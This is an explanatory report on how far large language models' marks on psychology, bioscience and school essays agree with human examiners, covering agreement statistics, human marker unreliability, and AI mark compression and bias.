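# How reliably large language models mark and comment on specialised academic work

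## What marks and feedback are for, and how far human experts agree

Large language models are computer programs that write text in answer to instructions. Students, universities and academic journals now use them to judge specialised work, such as essays, exam scripts and research papers. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites national surveys in which 92% of UK undergraduates use generative AI and 88% have used it in preparing assessed work. Academic staff have begun to try the same systems for marking. In this report, an AI marker is a model that gives a mark to a student's work, and an AI reviewer is a model that writes criticisms of a research paper, with or without tools such as web search.

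The natural way to test a model's marks or feedback is to compare them with those of human experts. This is difficult because experts often disagree about the same piece of work, sometimes by a lot.

### Three jobs under one name

The phrase "AI feedback" is used for three different tasks. Marking means placing a piece of work on a scale. Finding flaws means identifying specific errors, such as a misread source or a statistical test that does not fit the data. Advising means telling the author what to do next, in terms the author can act on and in a way that improves the work or helps the student.

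Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at another. *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (Gibbs, 2024) describes a workshop exercise in which university teachers marked, out of 20, a long-division sum with the right answer but a mistake in the working. Hundreds of academics did the exercise over the years, and between them they gave every mark from 1 to 20. The mistake was easy to see, but they disagreed about how many marks to deduct for it. Some held that only the answer counted. Others gave 1 because they decided that the student must have cheated to get a right answer from faulty working.

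Marks, criticisms and advice each need a different test. Researchers can compare a mark with an examiner's mark. To test a criticism, they need either an expert to check whether it is true and whether it matters, or a text with a deliberately planted error. Advice is good if the next draft or essay is better, and researchers can find that out only by studying what authors do with the advice.

How much a marking error matters depends on how the mark is used. Summative assessment counts towards a grade or degree, while formative assessment is meant to help the student improve. A mark of 57 on a draft that deserved 61 does little harm if the comments are sound. On a final paper, the same error can move a student into a lower degree band. UK universities award a First from 70, an Upper Second from 60 to 69, a Lower Second from 50 to 59 and a Third from 40 to 49, and fail work below 40.

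### Reliability, validity and rubrics

Reliability is how little a mark changes with the marker, the run or the occasion. Validity is whether the mark reflects the knowledge or skill that the assessor wants to measure. The usual starting point for both is classical test theory, which Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, set out in a single line:

X = T + E

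Here X is the mark that a candidate receives, T is the "true score" (the average the candidate would get if the whole exercise could run again and again) and E is error. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from true scores, so it runs from 0 to 1. The typical size of the error follows from it:

standard deviation of errors = √(1 − r) × standard deviation of marks

In a class whose marks have a standard deviation of 10, a reliability of .95 leaves a typical error of about 2 marks, and a reliability of .58 leaves one of about 6.5. The assessment researcher Dylan Wiliam, whom Meadows and Billington follow here, recommends a reliability of at least .90, and preferably more than .95, for high-stakes tests. He calculated that even at .95, converting marks into grades would put 24% of pupils in the wrong level of England's national tests for 14-year-olds.

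In classical test theory, a test's validity can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, so an unreliable mark cannot be very valid. But pursuing reliability can also make marks less valid. Gibbs retells the story of a school science question that asked how to measure the height of a tower with a barometer. The marking scheme accepted only one answer, taking the air pressure at the top and bottom and applying a formula. Students who proposed dropping the barometer and timing its fall, or swinging it on a long string as a pendulum, scored zero. Markers who follow such a scheme will agree with each other almost perfectly, but their marks will be a poor measure of flexible scientific thinking.

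A marking scheme of this kind is a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain or show, with the credit for each part. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) finds that rubrics raise agreement between human markers, especially when the rubric is written for one task and comes with sample answers or training. But markers using the same rubric still differ in how harshly they mark and how they interpret its criteria.

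### Measuring agreement between two markers

Two markers can differ in several ways at once. *Quantifying marker agreement* (Bramley, 2007), a guide from the research division of a British exam board, lists four: what they think makes one answer better than another, how severe they are, how widely they spread their marks across the scale, and how erratic they are. No single statistic measures all four, so studies of AI markers usually report several.

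Correlation describes how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's version uses the marks themselves and Spearman's uses only the rank order. Both stay the same if one marker is more severe than the other by the same amount on every piece of work.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between two markers' marks, ignoring which mark is higher. It is easy to understand because it is measured in marks. If the researcher keeps the plus and minus signs, the average measures bias instead, and a marker who is too generous as often as too harsh will score close to zero.

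Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects agreement for chance and gives large disagreements far more weight than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

In this formula, Oᵢⱼ is the share of scripts that got mark i from one marker and mark j from the other, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of marks were paired at random, and k is the number of points on the scale. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between two marks for the same script to the average squared gap between randomly paired marks. Identical marks give 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, a gap of ten marks counts a hundred times as much as a gap of one.

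The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between scripts rather than from differences between markers or from noise. One form ignores differences in severity between markers, and another counts them as error. Researchers can calculate either form for a single marker or for the average of a panel, and the panel figure is always higher if the markers agree at all. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the study reports which version it used.

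These numbers can mislead, as an invented example shows. An examiner marks five scripts, with a pass mark of 40. An AI marker puts them in the same order but gives each one three points too many.

| Script | Examiner | AI marker | Examiner's result | AI marker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 40 | Fail | Third |
| B | 39 | 42 | Fail | Third |
| C | 52 | 55 | Lower Second | Lower Second |
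| D | 58 | 61 | Lower Second | Upper Second |
| E | 68 | 71 | Upper Second | First |

The correlation is exactly 1. The ICC is 1 if it ignores severity and .97 if it does not. For QWK, the average squared gap on the same script is 9 and the average squared gap across all 25 possible pairings is 280.5, so QWK = 1 − 9/280.5, or about .97. All these figures are perfect or nearly so, yet the AI marker passed both of the students who failed and put four of the five scripts in the wrong band. The MAE of 3 gives some sign of the problem. A university could correct the marks by subtracting three from each, but only if it had checked for the shift.

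QWK also depends on how spread out the class's marks are. If the examiner's marks were 57, 59, 61, 63 and 65, the same three-point shift would give a QWK of only .64, with the correlation still at 1 and the MAE still at 3. Bramley objects to the kappa family of statistics partly for this reason. He also thinks beating chance is a strange standard for an examiner, because an exam board wants to know how far the examiner falls short of perfection.

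Gibbs had several markers assess two sets of final-year projects from one department, written ten years apart, to see whether standards had slipped. The average mark and the spread of marks had hardly changed, but the markers ranked the projects very differently, which a comparison of averages would not have shown. Some markers' marks followed the quality of the academic content, while others' followed the writing and referencing, and this second group also marked more generously.

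### How far human markers agree

For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) put the same one-hour question in the contracts exam at 16 US law schools and collected five answers from each. Law professors (17, by Nagl's count) then graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale, without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation for a single professor was .58, and the reliability of the average over all the professors was .96.

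Both numbers describe the same grades, and a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula connects them. If one marker has reliability r, the average of n markers has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at .58, the reliability of the combined marks is .73 for two professors, .85 for four and .96 for seventeen. Each professor had biases and occasional lapses, and most of these cancelled out in a large enough panel. Any report that an AI marker "agrees with experts" therefore needs to specify whether it was compared with one expert or a panel.

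For UK university work, Corsi and colleagues base their human benchmark on correlations between .47 and .93, taken from two studies of paired marking. This range slightly overstates how closely markers agree, because it leaves out the worse of the two years in one of the studies. In that study, Laming (1990) examined the marks that pairs of examiners gave in one university examination without seeing each other's marks. The correlations ran from .47 to .72 in one year and from .13 to .37 in the omitted year. Laming concluded that marking in the omitted year was too imprecise to support the degree classes that students received.

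Dracup (1997) reached a more favourable conclusion about marking on a psychology degree. First and second markers correlated at .47 to .93 on compulsory units, though on some small optional units the two sets of marks had no statistically significant relation. Once Dracup averaged each student's marks over all units, the correlation rose to .93, and he judged the degree classes adequately reliable. The two findings are compatible, because the total of many papers marked by many people can be fairly reliable even when the mark on a single paper is not.

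Other studies suggest that such low agreement is not unusual. Meadows and Billington report that marks given by pairs of examiners to history honours scripts in the 1930s had an average correlation of .44, with one pair at −.41. In a 1969 study for the National Union of Students, five markers read essays by 50 candidates, and their marks for the same script differed by an average of 19 out of 100. In *Double Marking Revisited*, Brooks (2004) describes how Newstead and Dennis (1994) gave six psychology scripts to 14 experienced examiners. One essay received both a 50 and an 85. German law exams show gaps on a similar scale. Individual markers are not reliably consistent either. When readers at California State University unknowingly re-read two essays after a year, they repeated their earlier score on a six-point scale only 20% of the time.

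How closely markers agree depends heavily on the subject and type of question. In the 1970s, different markers' scores for physics and electronic engineering scripts usually correlated at .9 or above. At the Open University, essay questions gave markers the most trouble in every faculty. Markers do not always agree in technical subjects, however. When Haley, Thomas and colleagues had five people mark 50 student answers to each of 18 computer science questions, agreement varied widely from question to question.

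*Exploring the Value of Double Marking in Dissertation Assessments* (Steele and Shaw, 2022) compared first and second markers' grades for each section of 288 sport and exercise science dissertations at one UK university. Grades varied far more between students than between markers, and the two markers gave the same grade about 60% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only .11 on a kappa-type index. Because that index counts only exact matches on an 18-step scale, .11 probably understates how closely the markers agreed. However, Steele and Shaw suspect that second markers try to guess the first marker's grade and that pairs sometimes change their grades after talking, so the recorded grades may overstate agreement.

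Markers can become more consistent by discussing their work. Gibbs points out that most of the studies with alarming results kept markers apart, whereas colleagues in a department discuss borderline cases for years and slowly come to mark alike. Oxford's law faculty had examiners mark in one room and compare notes as they went, and then needed to double mark only the answers near a class boundary. For anyone testing an AI marker, discussion makes the human mark a more stable comparison, but the agreed standard may be local to that department and so unknown to an outsider. In Gibbs's experience, even new human markers can take a couple of years to mark as their colleagues do. Reviewers of research papers rarely have any such shared practice. Gibbs describes journal reviewers who praised and condemned the same article of his on entirely different grounds, and experiments with conference committees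 have since measured how often reviewers disagree in this way.

### What follows from an imperfect reference

Suppose an AI marker gave every law answer its true score, the grade a very large panel would settle on. Its marks would still correlate with a single professor's at only √.58, or about .76, because the professor's marks contain error. In general, the highest correlation to expect between an AI marker and one human marker is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If pairs of human markers correlate at .47, a flawless AI marker would correlate with one of them at only about .69; if they correlate at .93, it could reach .96. An AI marker could exceed this limit only by sharing the particular leanings of the examiner whose marks serve as the reference.

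The correlations between human markers are a benchmark for an AI marker but not strictly a limit, although Corsi and colleagues call them "both a benchmark and a ceiling". Two of Klein and Hart's professors would correlate at about .58, so an AI marker that correlated at .70 with one of them would be closer to the consensus than a typical colleague is.

Human error also distorts the pattern of an AI marker's mistakes. If a professor's marks have a reliability of .58, the scripts they rate ten points above average on a 100-point scale will have true scores averaging only 5.8 points above it, because some of those scripts were marked too generously. A perfect AI marker would therefore seem to undermark these scripts by about four points, and to overmark the scripts rated ten points below average by as much. This looks the same as compression, a marker's tendency to give marks that are too high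 for weak work and too low for strong work. For each extra point from the examiner, however, a perfect AI marker's marks should rise on average by a fraction of a point equal to the examiner's reliability. If they rise by much less than that, the examiner's errors cannot be the whole explanation, and the AI marker is compressing its marks.

Systematic error still matters, because averaging does not remove it as it does random error. If a typical human marker's random error is 6.5 marks, then over 100 scripts it moves the mean by only about 0.65. A three-point shift like the one in the five-script example would therefore stand out, provided the reference marks came from more than one examiner. With a single examiner, nobody could tell whether the examiner or the marker being tested was out of line. A consistent fault is also more serious in an AI marker than in a person, because one AI marking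 a whole degree would repeat its error in every unit. Dracup's students could rely on their degree classes because different people marked different units and their errors partly cancelled.

According to Brooks, the argument over whether averaging examiners' marks gets at the truth began in the 1960s, when Cox objected that adding examiners was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner replied that this is true only when each marker is highly consistent but hardly agrees with the others. When markers share some idea of quality, a larger panel measures that idea better. Pilliner seems right about the statistics, but his answer leaves open whether the shared idea is the one the exam should test.

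In Klein and Hart's study, the professors' average grade correlated at .56 with the length of the answer and at .25 with the quality of the handwriting. Two laymen graded the same answers, and their average correlated at .63 with the professors' average. A combination of the student's law school admission test score and the length of the answer correlated more strongly, at .68. Length may partly stand for substance, since a student who sees more issues has more to write about. A follow-up, *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970), found that high grades went with writing on major rather than minor issues and with arguing both sides, as a law teacher would hope. Still, a marker that knew no law could have given grades that correlated fairly well with those of a panel of law professors. Nagl accordingly treats agreement with human graders as evidence,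 but not proof, of validity and reliability.

Essay-scoring programs had this problem decades before language models. Shermis and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring* collects accounts of the main early systems, including Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, which dates from the 1960s, and the later Intelligent Essay Assessor, IntelliMetric and e-rater. Broadly, such programs measured features of a text and combined them using weights that developers had fitted to essays already marked by people. Later programs used neural networks to find the features. Many matched human marks well, but research from before language models established, as Corsi and colleagues recall, that a program could do so while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary instead of the qualities being assessed. Unlike these systems, a general-purpose language model can mark from an instruction and perhaps a rubric, without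 any marked examples.

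## AI marks compared with examiners' marks on university essays

Corsi and colleagues tested AI markers on 761 psychology assignments that three UK universities had already marked as part of a degree. Cambridge supplied 133 exam essays, Nottingham 172 pieces of coursework and Manchester Metropolitan University (Manchester Met) 456, including research reports, case studies and reflective writing as well as essays. Average length ranged from about 1,300 words at Cambridge to about 1,700 at Manchester Met. According to OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report from the same project, 125 student volunteers wrote all the assignments, and they may not be typical of their year groups.

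GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google marked the work in March 2026. All three companies have since released stronger models. Data protection rules limited the choice of models, and access limits ruled out Google's larger ones. Each model read one assignment at a time, with no marked examples and no memory of earlier assignments, and returned a mark that the university's scale allowed.

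The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three choices, each with three options:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, a short summary of the degree bands, or the university's full rubric.
- **Information about the marks:** none, the percentage of past work in each band, or those percentages plus a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree band first and then a mark within it.

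The researchers tested all 27 prompts with each model on a calibration set of 153 assignments, a fifth of the total. For each model, they kept the prompt with the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between the AI mark and the examiner's. They then ran that prompt on the other 608 assignments, the test set. Using separate assignments for the test avoided overstating the chosen prompt's accuracy.

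### Agreement at the three universities

On the test set, agreement was moderate at Cambridge and much weaker at the other two universities. The table gives results for each of the three models and for a weighted average of them, which gave more weight to the more accurate models. "Bias" is the average AI mark minus the average examiner's mark.

| University | AI marker | QWK | MAE | Same degree band | Bias |
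|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Claude Opus 4.6 | .493 | 6.3 | 54.7% | −4.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | .484 | 5.1 | 62.3% | −1.1 |
| | GPT-5.4 | .609 | 5.0 | 58.5% | −2.6 |
| | Weighted average | .607 | 5.2 | 63.2% | −2.5 |
| Nottingham | Claude Opus 4.6 | .409 | 5.9 | 47.8% | −3.7 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | .378 | 5.1 | 56.5% | −0.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | .345 | 5.7 | 47.8% | −2.9 |
| | Weighted average | .420 | 5.2 | 52.9% | −2.3 |
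| Manchester Met | Claude Opus 4.6 | .334 | 8.3 | 36.8% | −3.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | .318 | 8.6 | 34.3% | −1.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | .282 | 8.5 | 35.4% | −2.8 |
| | Weighted average | .344 | 8.3 | 34.9% | −2.7 |

The highest QWK from any method was .62 at Cambridge, .42 at Nottingham and .35 at Manchester Met. Of the three models, GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that funded the project, reports that band agreement ranged from 35% to 63% and considers this too low for confident use.

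Outside Cambridge, the AI marks were only slightly closer to the examiners' marks than a constant mark would have been. Giving every test script its university's average mark would have produced an RMSE of 9.0 at Cambridge, 7.0 at Nottingham and 11.2 at Manchester Met, compared with 7.3, 6.7 and 10.5 for the weighted average of the three models. Giving every script an Upper Second (a mark in the 60s) would have matched the examiner's band 53% of the time at Cambridge and 36% at Manchester Met, compared with 63% and 35% for the weighted average. The AI marks did contain information, since identical marks would have a QWK of zero and could not rank the scripts.

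Corsi and colleagues compare the rank correlations with their human benchmark of .47 to .93. The best single model reached .67 at Cambridge, within that range, but only .46 at Nottingham and .43 at Manchester Met. The last two are still higher than the correlations between human examiners in the bad year that the benchmark leaves out.

The universities' different mixes of strong and weak work explain little of the difference in accuracy. The weighted average's MAE was 3.1 points higher at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, and giving both universities the same mix of degree bands would remove only 12% of that gap. Even among scripts with marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. Bias varied with the kind of assignment at Manchester Met, where the models under-marked research and lab reports by an average of 6.0 points and coursework essays by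 1.4.

### Compression

All three models' marks varied less than the examiners' marks. When two assignments differed by 10 points in the examiners' marks, the models' marks differed by 2.5 to 3 points on average. The standard deviation of the AI marks was between 46% and 83% of that of the examiners' marks, depending on the model and the university.

| Examiner's mark | Average AI error (points) |
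|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

An error of that size moves students across degree bands. A script the examiner gave 45, a Third, would typically get about 57 from the AI marker, a Lower Second. A script the examiner gave 76, a First, would get about 64, an Upper Second. Manchester Met was affected most because 26% of its test scripts were Firsts, which the weighted average under-marked by 13.8 points.

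Compression also occurs outside psychology and in models other than these three. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) score 1,000 essays by US school pupils on a scale of 1 to 6. Every model compressed its scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that human raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays they had scored 1. The largest model had about 80 times as many parameters as the smallest, but size only weakly predicted accuracy, and newer releases were not reliably better than older ones from the same developer.

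### Attempts to remove the compression

The full rubric helped none of the three models in Corsi and colleagues' study. Compared with no rubric, it made almost no difference to the average error of Claude or GPT and added 1.26 points to Gemini's. Of the three winning prompts, two used no rubric and the third used only the short summary of degree bands.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found similar compression in bioscience essays. They suggest that rubrics may not prevent it because the descriptions of neighbouring bands often differ only in words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced markers have learned from other scripts what those words mean in a particular department, but a model given only the rubric and one essay lacks that information. This explanation is plausible, but neither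 study tested it by rewriting a rubric.

Telling the models what share of past work fell in each band cut the average error by 0.46 points for Claude and 0.48 for Gemini. It did not improve GPT's accuracy, and it lowered GPT's marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 points. Adding the warning about middling marks did not improve any model. It raised Claude's average error by 0.21 points and lowered both Claude's and GPT's marks further. The warning encouraged the models to use more of the scale but did not help them decide which essays deserved the extreme marks.

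The choice of prompt also affected some models more than others. Across the 27 prompts, Gemini's RMSE ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT's only from 8.8 to 9.5. A prompt that ranked well at one university often ranked badly at another. Gemini's best prompt overall had no rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge used the full rubric. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the prompt comparison used only 27 scripts from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham.

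**Averaging the models.** Averaging several markers helps most when their errors are independent. If n markers have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two correlate at c, the typical error of their average is

√((1 + (n − 1) × c) / n) × the typical error of one marker

With three markers and independent errors (c = 0), averaging cuts the typical error to 58% of its original size. In Corsi and colleagues' test, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from .90 to .93, and with c at .91 the formula gives 97%. The results match this. The three models had RMSEs of 9.5 to 9.6 across all the test scripts, and the weighted average had an RMSE of 9.3. All three models were wrong in the same direction on 63% of scripts, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated. If three models mark a First-class essay at 62, 64 and 66, the average is 64, which is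 still too low.

Rangel and Davalos also found that the best single model did better on school essays than the median score of several models. It had a QWK of .604, compared with .594 for the median of their three best models and .535 for the median of 17 models.

The last remedy was to adjust the marks after the model had given them. Adding a constant works when marks are generally too low. The researchers used the calibration set to calculate a correction of 3.9 points for Claude. Adding it to every Claude mark raised quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) across all three universities from .393 to .459 and cut mean absolute error (MAE) from 7.4 to 6.7.

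Compression needs a different correction, which stretches the AI's marks away from the middle until they are as spread out as the examiners'. The factor needed was 1.4 at Nottingham, 1.9 at Manchester Met and 2.1 at Cambridge. But stretching enlarges mistakes as well as real differences. Suppose an AI marker whose marks centre on 61 gives 66 to two essays, one of which deserves 75 and the other 61. Doubling the distance from the centre turns both marks into 71. The error on the first essay falls from 9 points to 4, but the error on the second rises from 5 to 10. For Claude, stretching raised QWK to .491 but also raised the MAE to 7.6, worse than with no correction.

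Compression partly results from a marker's limited ability to tell better essays from worse ones. If a set of predictions correlates with examiners' marks at .47, rescaling them to minimise squared error leaves them with only 47% of the examiners' spread. The researchers chose prompts by RMSE, which may have favoured prompts that produced marks near the middle. Stretching the marks restores the spread but adds no information about which essays are better.

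Rangel and Davalos conclude more hopefully from their school essays that the problem is how models use the scale rather than their ability. They used 100 essays with human scores to set new boundaries between the six score levels, which is a more flexible correction than a uniform stretch. Applied to the average of the three best models, this raised QWK to only .621, from .575 for the best uncorrected model. When they added essay length, QWK rose to .758, about the level of agreement between human raters. Length alone, with no AI marks, reached .688. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding length, which the human raters tended to reward. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to decide scores that matter, since pupils could gain marks by writing more.

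### Repeatable marks can be wrong

The models' errors were largely consistent from one run to the next. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 of the assignments five times. The intraclass correlation between runs was .998 for Claude, .999 for Gemini and .968 for GPT, far higher than human markers achieve when they re-read old scripts. Claude and Gemini put at least 98% of the scripts in the same degree band every time, and GPT did so for 87%. The researchers used the models' least random setting, so users of an ordinary chat window may see more variation.

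This consistency is compatible with a QWK of .33, because a marker that gives the same First-class essay 64 every time is perfectly consistent. Running the same model again and averaging the results would gain almost nothing, because the main errors would recur each time.

Agreement between different models is no better as a sign of accuracy. The three models agreed most closely with each other at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the examiners. Their agreement also looks weaker when measured by degree band than by correlation. OpRaise reports that at least two of the three models chose the same band for over 99% of scripts, but all three did so for only 56%. Staff and students in its focus groups were less willing to accept such variation from AI systems than from people.

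Each model gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with every mark, but these ratings did not show which marks were likely to be wrong. The ratings hardly varied. Claude's was 62 in 56% of cases and Gemini's was 85 in 47%. Claude's ratings had no relation to its errors, while GPT and Gemini gave slightly higher ratings when their errors were larger. A university could not use these ratings to decide which scripts to send to a person.

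### Length, vocabulary and style

To see what the marks depended on, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as word count, variety of vocabulary, sentence length and spelling errors. The examiners' marks correlated reliably with 5 of them: use of rarer words, two readability scores, and errors in grammar and spelling. The weighted average of the AI marks correlated reliably with 20. The correlations were in the same direction for examiners and AI but were usually stronger for the AI.

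The count of 20 against 5 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because averaging three models' marks removes some random variation and makes any remaining pattern easier to detect. In a fairer comparison, which takes the models one at a time, surface features and the student's university together accounted for 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 11% of the variation in examiners' marks. The pattern also varied by university. AI marks correlated more strongly than examiners' marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Met and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

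Many of the features overlap, so the researchers combined them into six broader measures. Length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both the AI marks and the examiners' marks, and a rich vocabulary also predicted both. Sentence complexity was the only measure on which the two differed. More complex sentences went with higher AI marks but had no detectable link to the examiners' marks, although the estimate for the examiners is imprecise and does not rule out a modest effect. The full analysis shows that the examiners' marks also rose with length, although ai@cam's summary describes the AI marks as oversensitive to features like length.

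Corsi and colleagues cite evidence that older scoring programs rewarded length and vocabulary, including a 2002 attempt by Powers and colleagues to "stump" e-rater and a 2014 paper in which Perelman accused the leading programs of counting words. Some older programs gave higher scores to essays that repeated the same text. A language model does not necessarily have that weakness. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that duplicating text generally lowered the score in tests of one scoring system built on a language model. Spelling mistakes had little effect on that system's scores until more than 30% of the characters were wrong, and answers that ignored the question often got the lowest possible score.

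On school essays, language models seem to reward length less than people do. In Rangel and Davalos's test, the rank correlation between essay length and score was .73 for the human raters and typically .42 for the models. On the six-point scale, the typical model marked the shortest fifth of essays half a point too high and the longest fifth about 0.8 points too low. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) similarly concludes that the models it covers tended to mark below human raters because they were stricter, not because they overvalued length.

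Longer answers may also score higher because they contain more substance, as may have happened in Klein and Hart's law exams. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tests this with answers written by AI models. All six AI markers gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with typical correlations between .60 and .74. But a group of answers averaging about 230 characters had almost the same average score (.875) as a group averaging about 520 (.868). Longer answers to the same question covered more of the points in the rubric, and using more words to make the same points did not raise the score.

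Corsi and colleagues' findings on style are also correlations, so they do not show that a student could raise an AI mark by adding subordinate clauses, though they give a good reason to test it. If the effect is real, it would favour students with a particular educational or language background, and anyone who used a writing tool to make their sentences more elaborate.

### Why bioscience essays got generous marks

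Corsi and colleagues found that all three models marked below the examiners on average, whereas Kay and colleagues mostly found that models marked above them. Kay's team chose 50 first-year bioscience essays, of about 1,500 words each, to cover as wide a range of marks as possible. Students at one UK university had submitted the essays in spring 2024. Two versions of ChatGPT, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked each essay and the student's log of how they had researched it. The models gave separate marks on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these into an overall mark using the module's weights.

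The average overall mark from the human markers was 66.1. The models' averages depended heavily on how the researchers presented the essays:

- **Rubric and essay only:** ChatGPT-4o averaged 1.2 points above the human markers, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 points below.
- **Rubric only, with all the essays one after another in the same chat:** ChatGPT-4o averaged 7.1 points above and GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 above.
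- **With examples of human marks, or of marks and feedback:** both models were again too generous, by between 2 and about 5 points.

GPT-5.1's average mark therefore changed by almost 11 points when only the arrangement of the essays was different. Kay and colleagues suspect that marks rose as the chat went on, but they did not analyse the order of the essays. In a single long chat, the model's input includes its earlier marks and comments, so one generous mark could influence the next.

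The two studies largely agree when their conditions are alike. Corsi and colleagues started afresh with each assignment and gave no marked examples, and GPT-5.4 marked 2.6 to 2.9 points too harshly. In the closest equivalent in Kay and colleagues' study, the first condition, GPT-5.1 marked 3.6 points too harshly and ChatGPT-4o was about right. Corsi and colleagues' best-performing prompts also included the percentages of past work in each band, which had lowered GPT's marks further.

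The models also differed, and AI markers have no general tendency to be harsh or generous. Of the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested, 12 scored below human raters on average, and two versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V4, differed by about a third of a point on the six-point scale. The mix of essays does not explain the generosity, because the bioscience essays had a higher average mark than the psychology assignments, and a marker that pulled every mark towards 61 would have been harsher on the bioscience essays.

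In both studies, the AI marks fell within a narrower range than the human marks, and the effect was more extreme for the bioscience essays. There, the models' marks rose by only 0.04 of a point for each extra point from the human marker. An essay the human marked at 50 would get about 66 from the AI on average, and one marked at 80 would get about 67. Giving the models examples of human marks and feedback did not correct this.

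The average marks from ChatGPT-4o and the human examiners also differed more on some single criteria than on the overall mark. In one condition the AI average for "content" was 16.1 points above the human average, and in another its average for "presentation" was 8 points below. These differences partly cancelled out when the researchers combined the seven criterion marks. A student deciding what to work on would therefore get worse guidance from the criterion marks than the overall averages suggest. For individual essays, the overall AI mark ranged from 24 points too low to 21 too high.

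### How much of the gap is human error?

Both studies treat one human mark as the right answer, which is the main objection to them. Each bioscience essay had a single marker. Each psychology assignment had one final mark, which the university had moderated (checked for consistency with other marks), but no independent second mark survived. Some of the "AI error" must therefore be examiners' error, as both teams acknowledge.

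A perfect AI marker's marks would rise by a fraction of a point, equal to the examiner's reliability, for each extra point the examiner gave. This allows a rough test of how much of the apparent compression human error could explain. In Corsi and colleagues' data, the rise was .27 of a point for the weighted average, so human error could explain all of the compression only if the reliability of the universities' marks was as low as .27.

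The surface features lead to a similar figure for reliability. They account for 11% of the variation in examiners' marks and 32% to 37% in the models' marks. Random error in the examiners' marks would weaken their link with language, and dividing by the reliability corrects for this. For such error to explain the whole gap, the reliability would have to be between .30 and .35. Human marking has sometimes been that unreliable, as in Laming's worse year, but most studies of paired marking find higher figures. Reliability that low would be surprising across moderated marks from 50 modules at three universities.

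A more ordinary level of human error would still account for much of the gap. The slope implies that the Firsts in the test set averaged about 76, or 12.5 points above the average script. If the examiners' marks were as reliable as a single law professor's in Klein and Hart's study (.58), a perfect marker would put those Firsts about 5 points lower than the examiners did. The models' general harshness accounts for another 2.5 points, so compression by the AI would explain only about 4 of the 11.9 points. If the examiners' reliability were .9, compression would explain about 8. The 11.9-point gap therefore fairly describes how far AI marks differed from official marks, but it overstates how badly the models misjudged the work.

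Human error could explain more of the disagreement between AI and examiners at Cambridge than at the other universities. The averaged AI marks had a correlation of .68 with the examiners' marks. A perfect marker would get the same correlation if the examiners' marks had a reliability of .46, close to the bottom of the published range. But in that case the perfect marker's marks would have about 68% of the examiners' spread. The AI marks had less than half, since they had to be stretched by a factor of 2.1 to match the examiners' spread.

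Human error also weakens the evidence that the models share mistakes. If an examiner gives 72 to an essay worth 62, three accurate models will all appear to be ten points too low. Corsi and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing scripts with the same human mark, and the models' errors still correlated at .74 to .78. But scripts with the same human mark are not all equally good, and three good markers would agree about which ones were better. The correlation therefore reflects both shared bias and a shared ability to recognise better scripts. In the same way, less consistent marking by examiners at Manchester Met could help explain why the models there agreed with each other but not with the examiners. Independent second marks would be needed to separate the models' shared bias from the examiners' errors.

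School essays offer some evidence of this kind. Human raters of the essays that Rangel and Davalos used agree with each other at a QWK of .745. If that is roughly the reliability of the scores, a perfect marker should score the essays that people gave a 6 about 3.7 points higher, on average, than those they gave a 1. The open-weight models' averages differed by only 1.85 points. Human error cannot explain a shortfall that large, so the models were compressing their scores.

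Newer models from the leading laboratories may do better. Rangel and Davalos also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 of the essays. The models reached QWKs of .748 and .734, about the same as human raters, but with so few essays the true figure for Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from .59 to .85.

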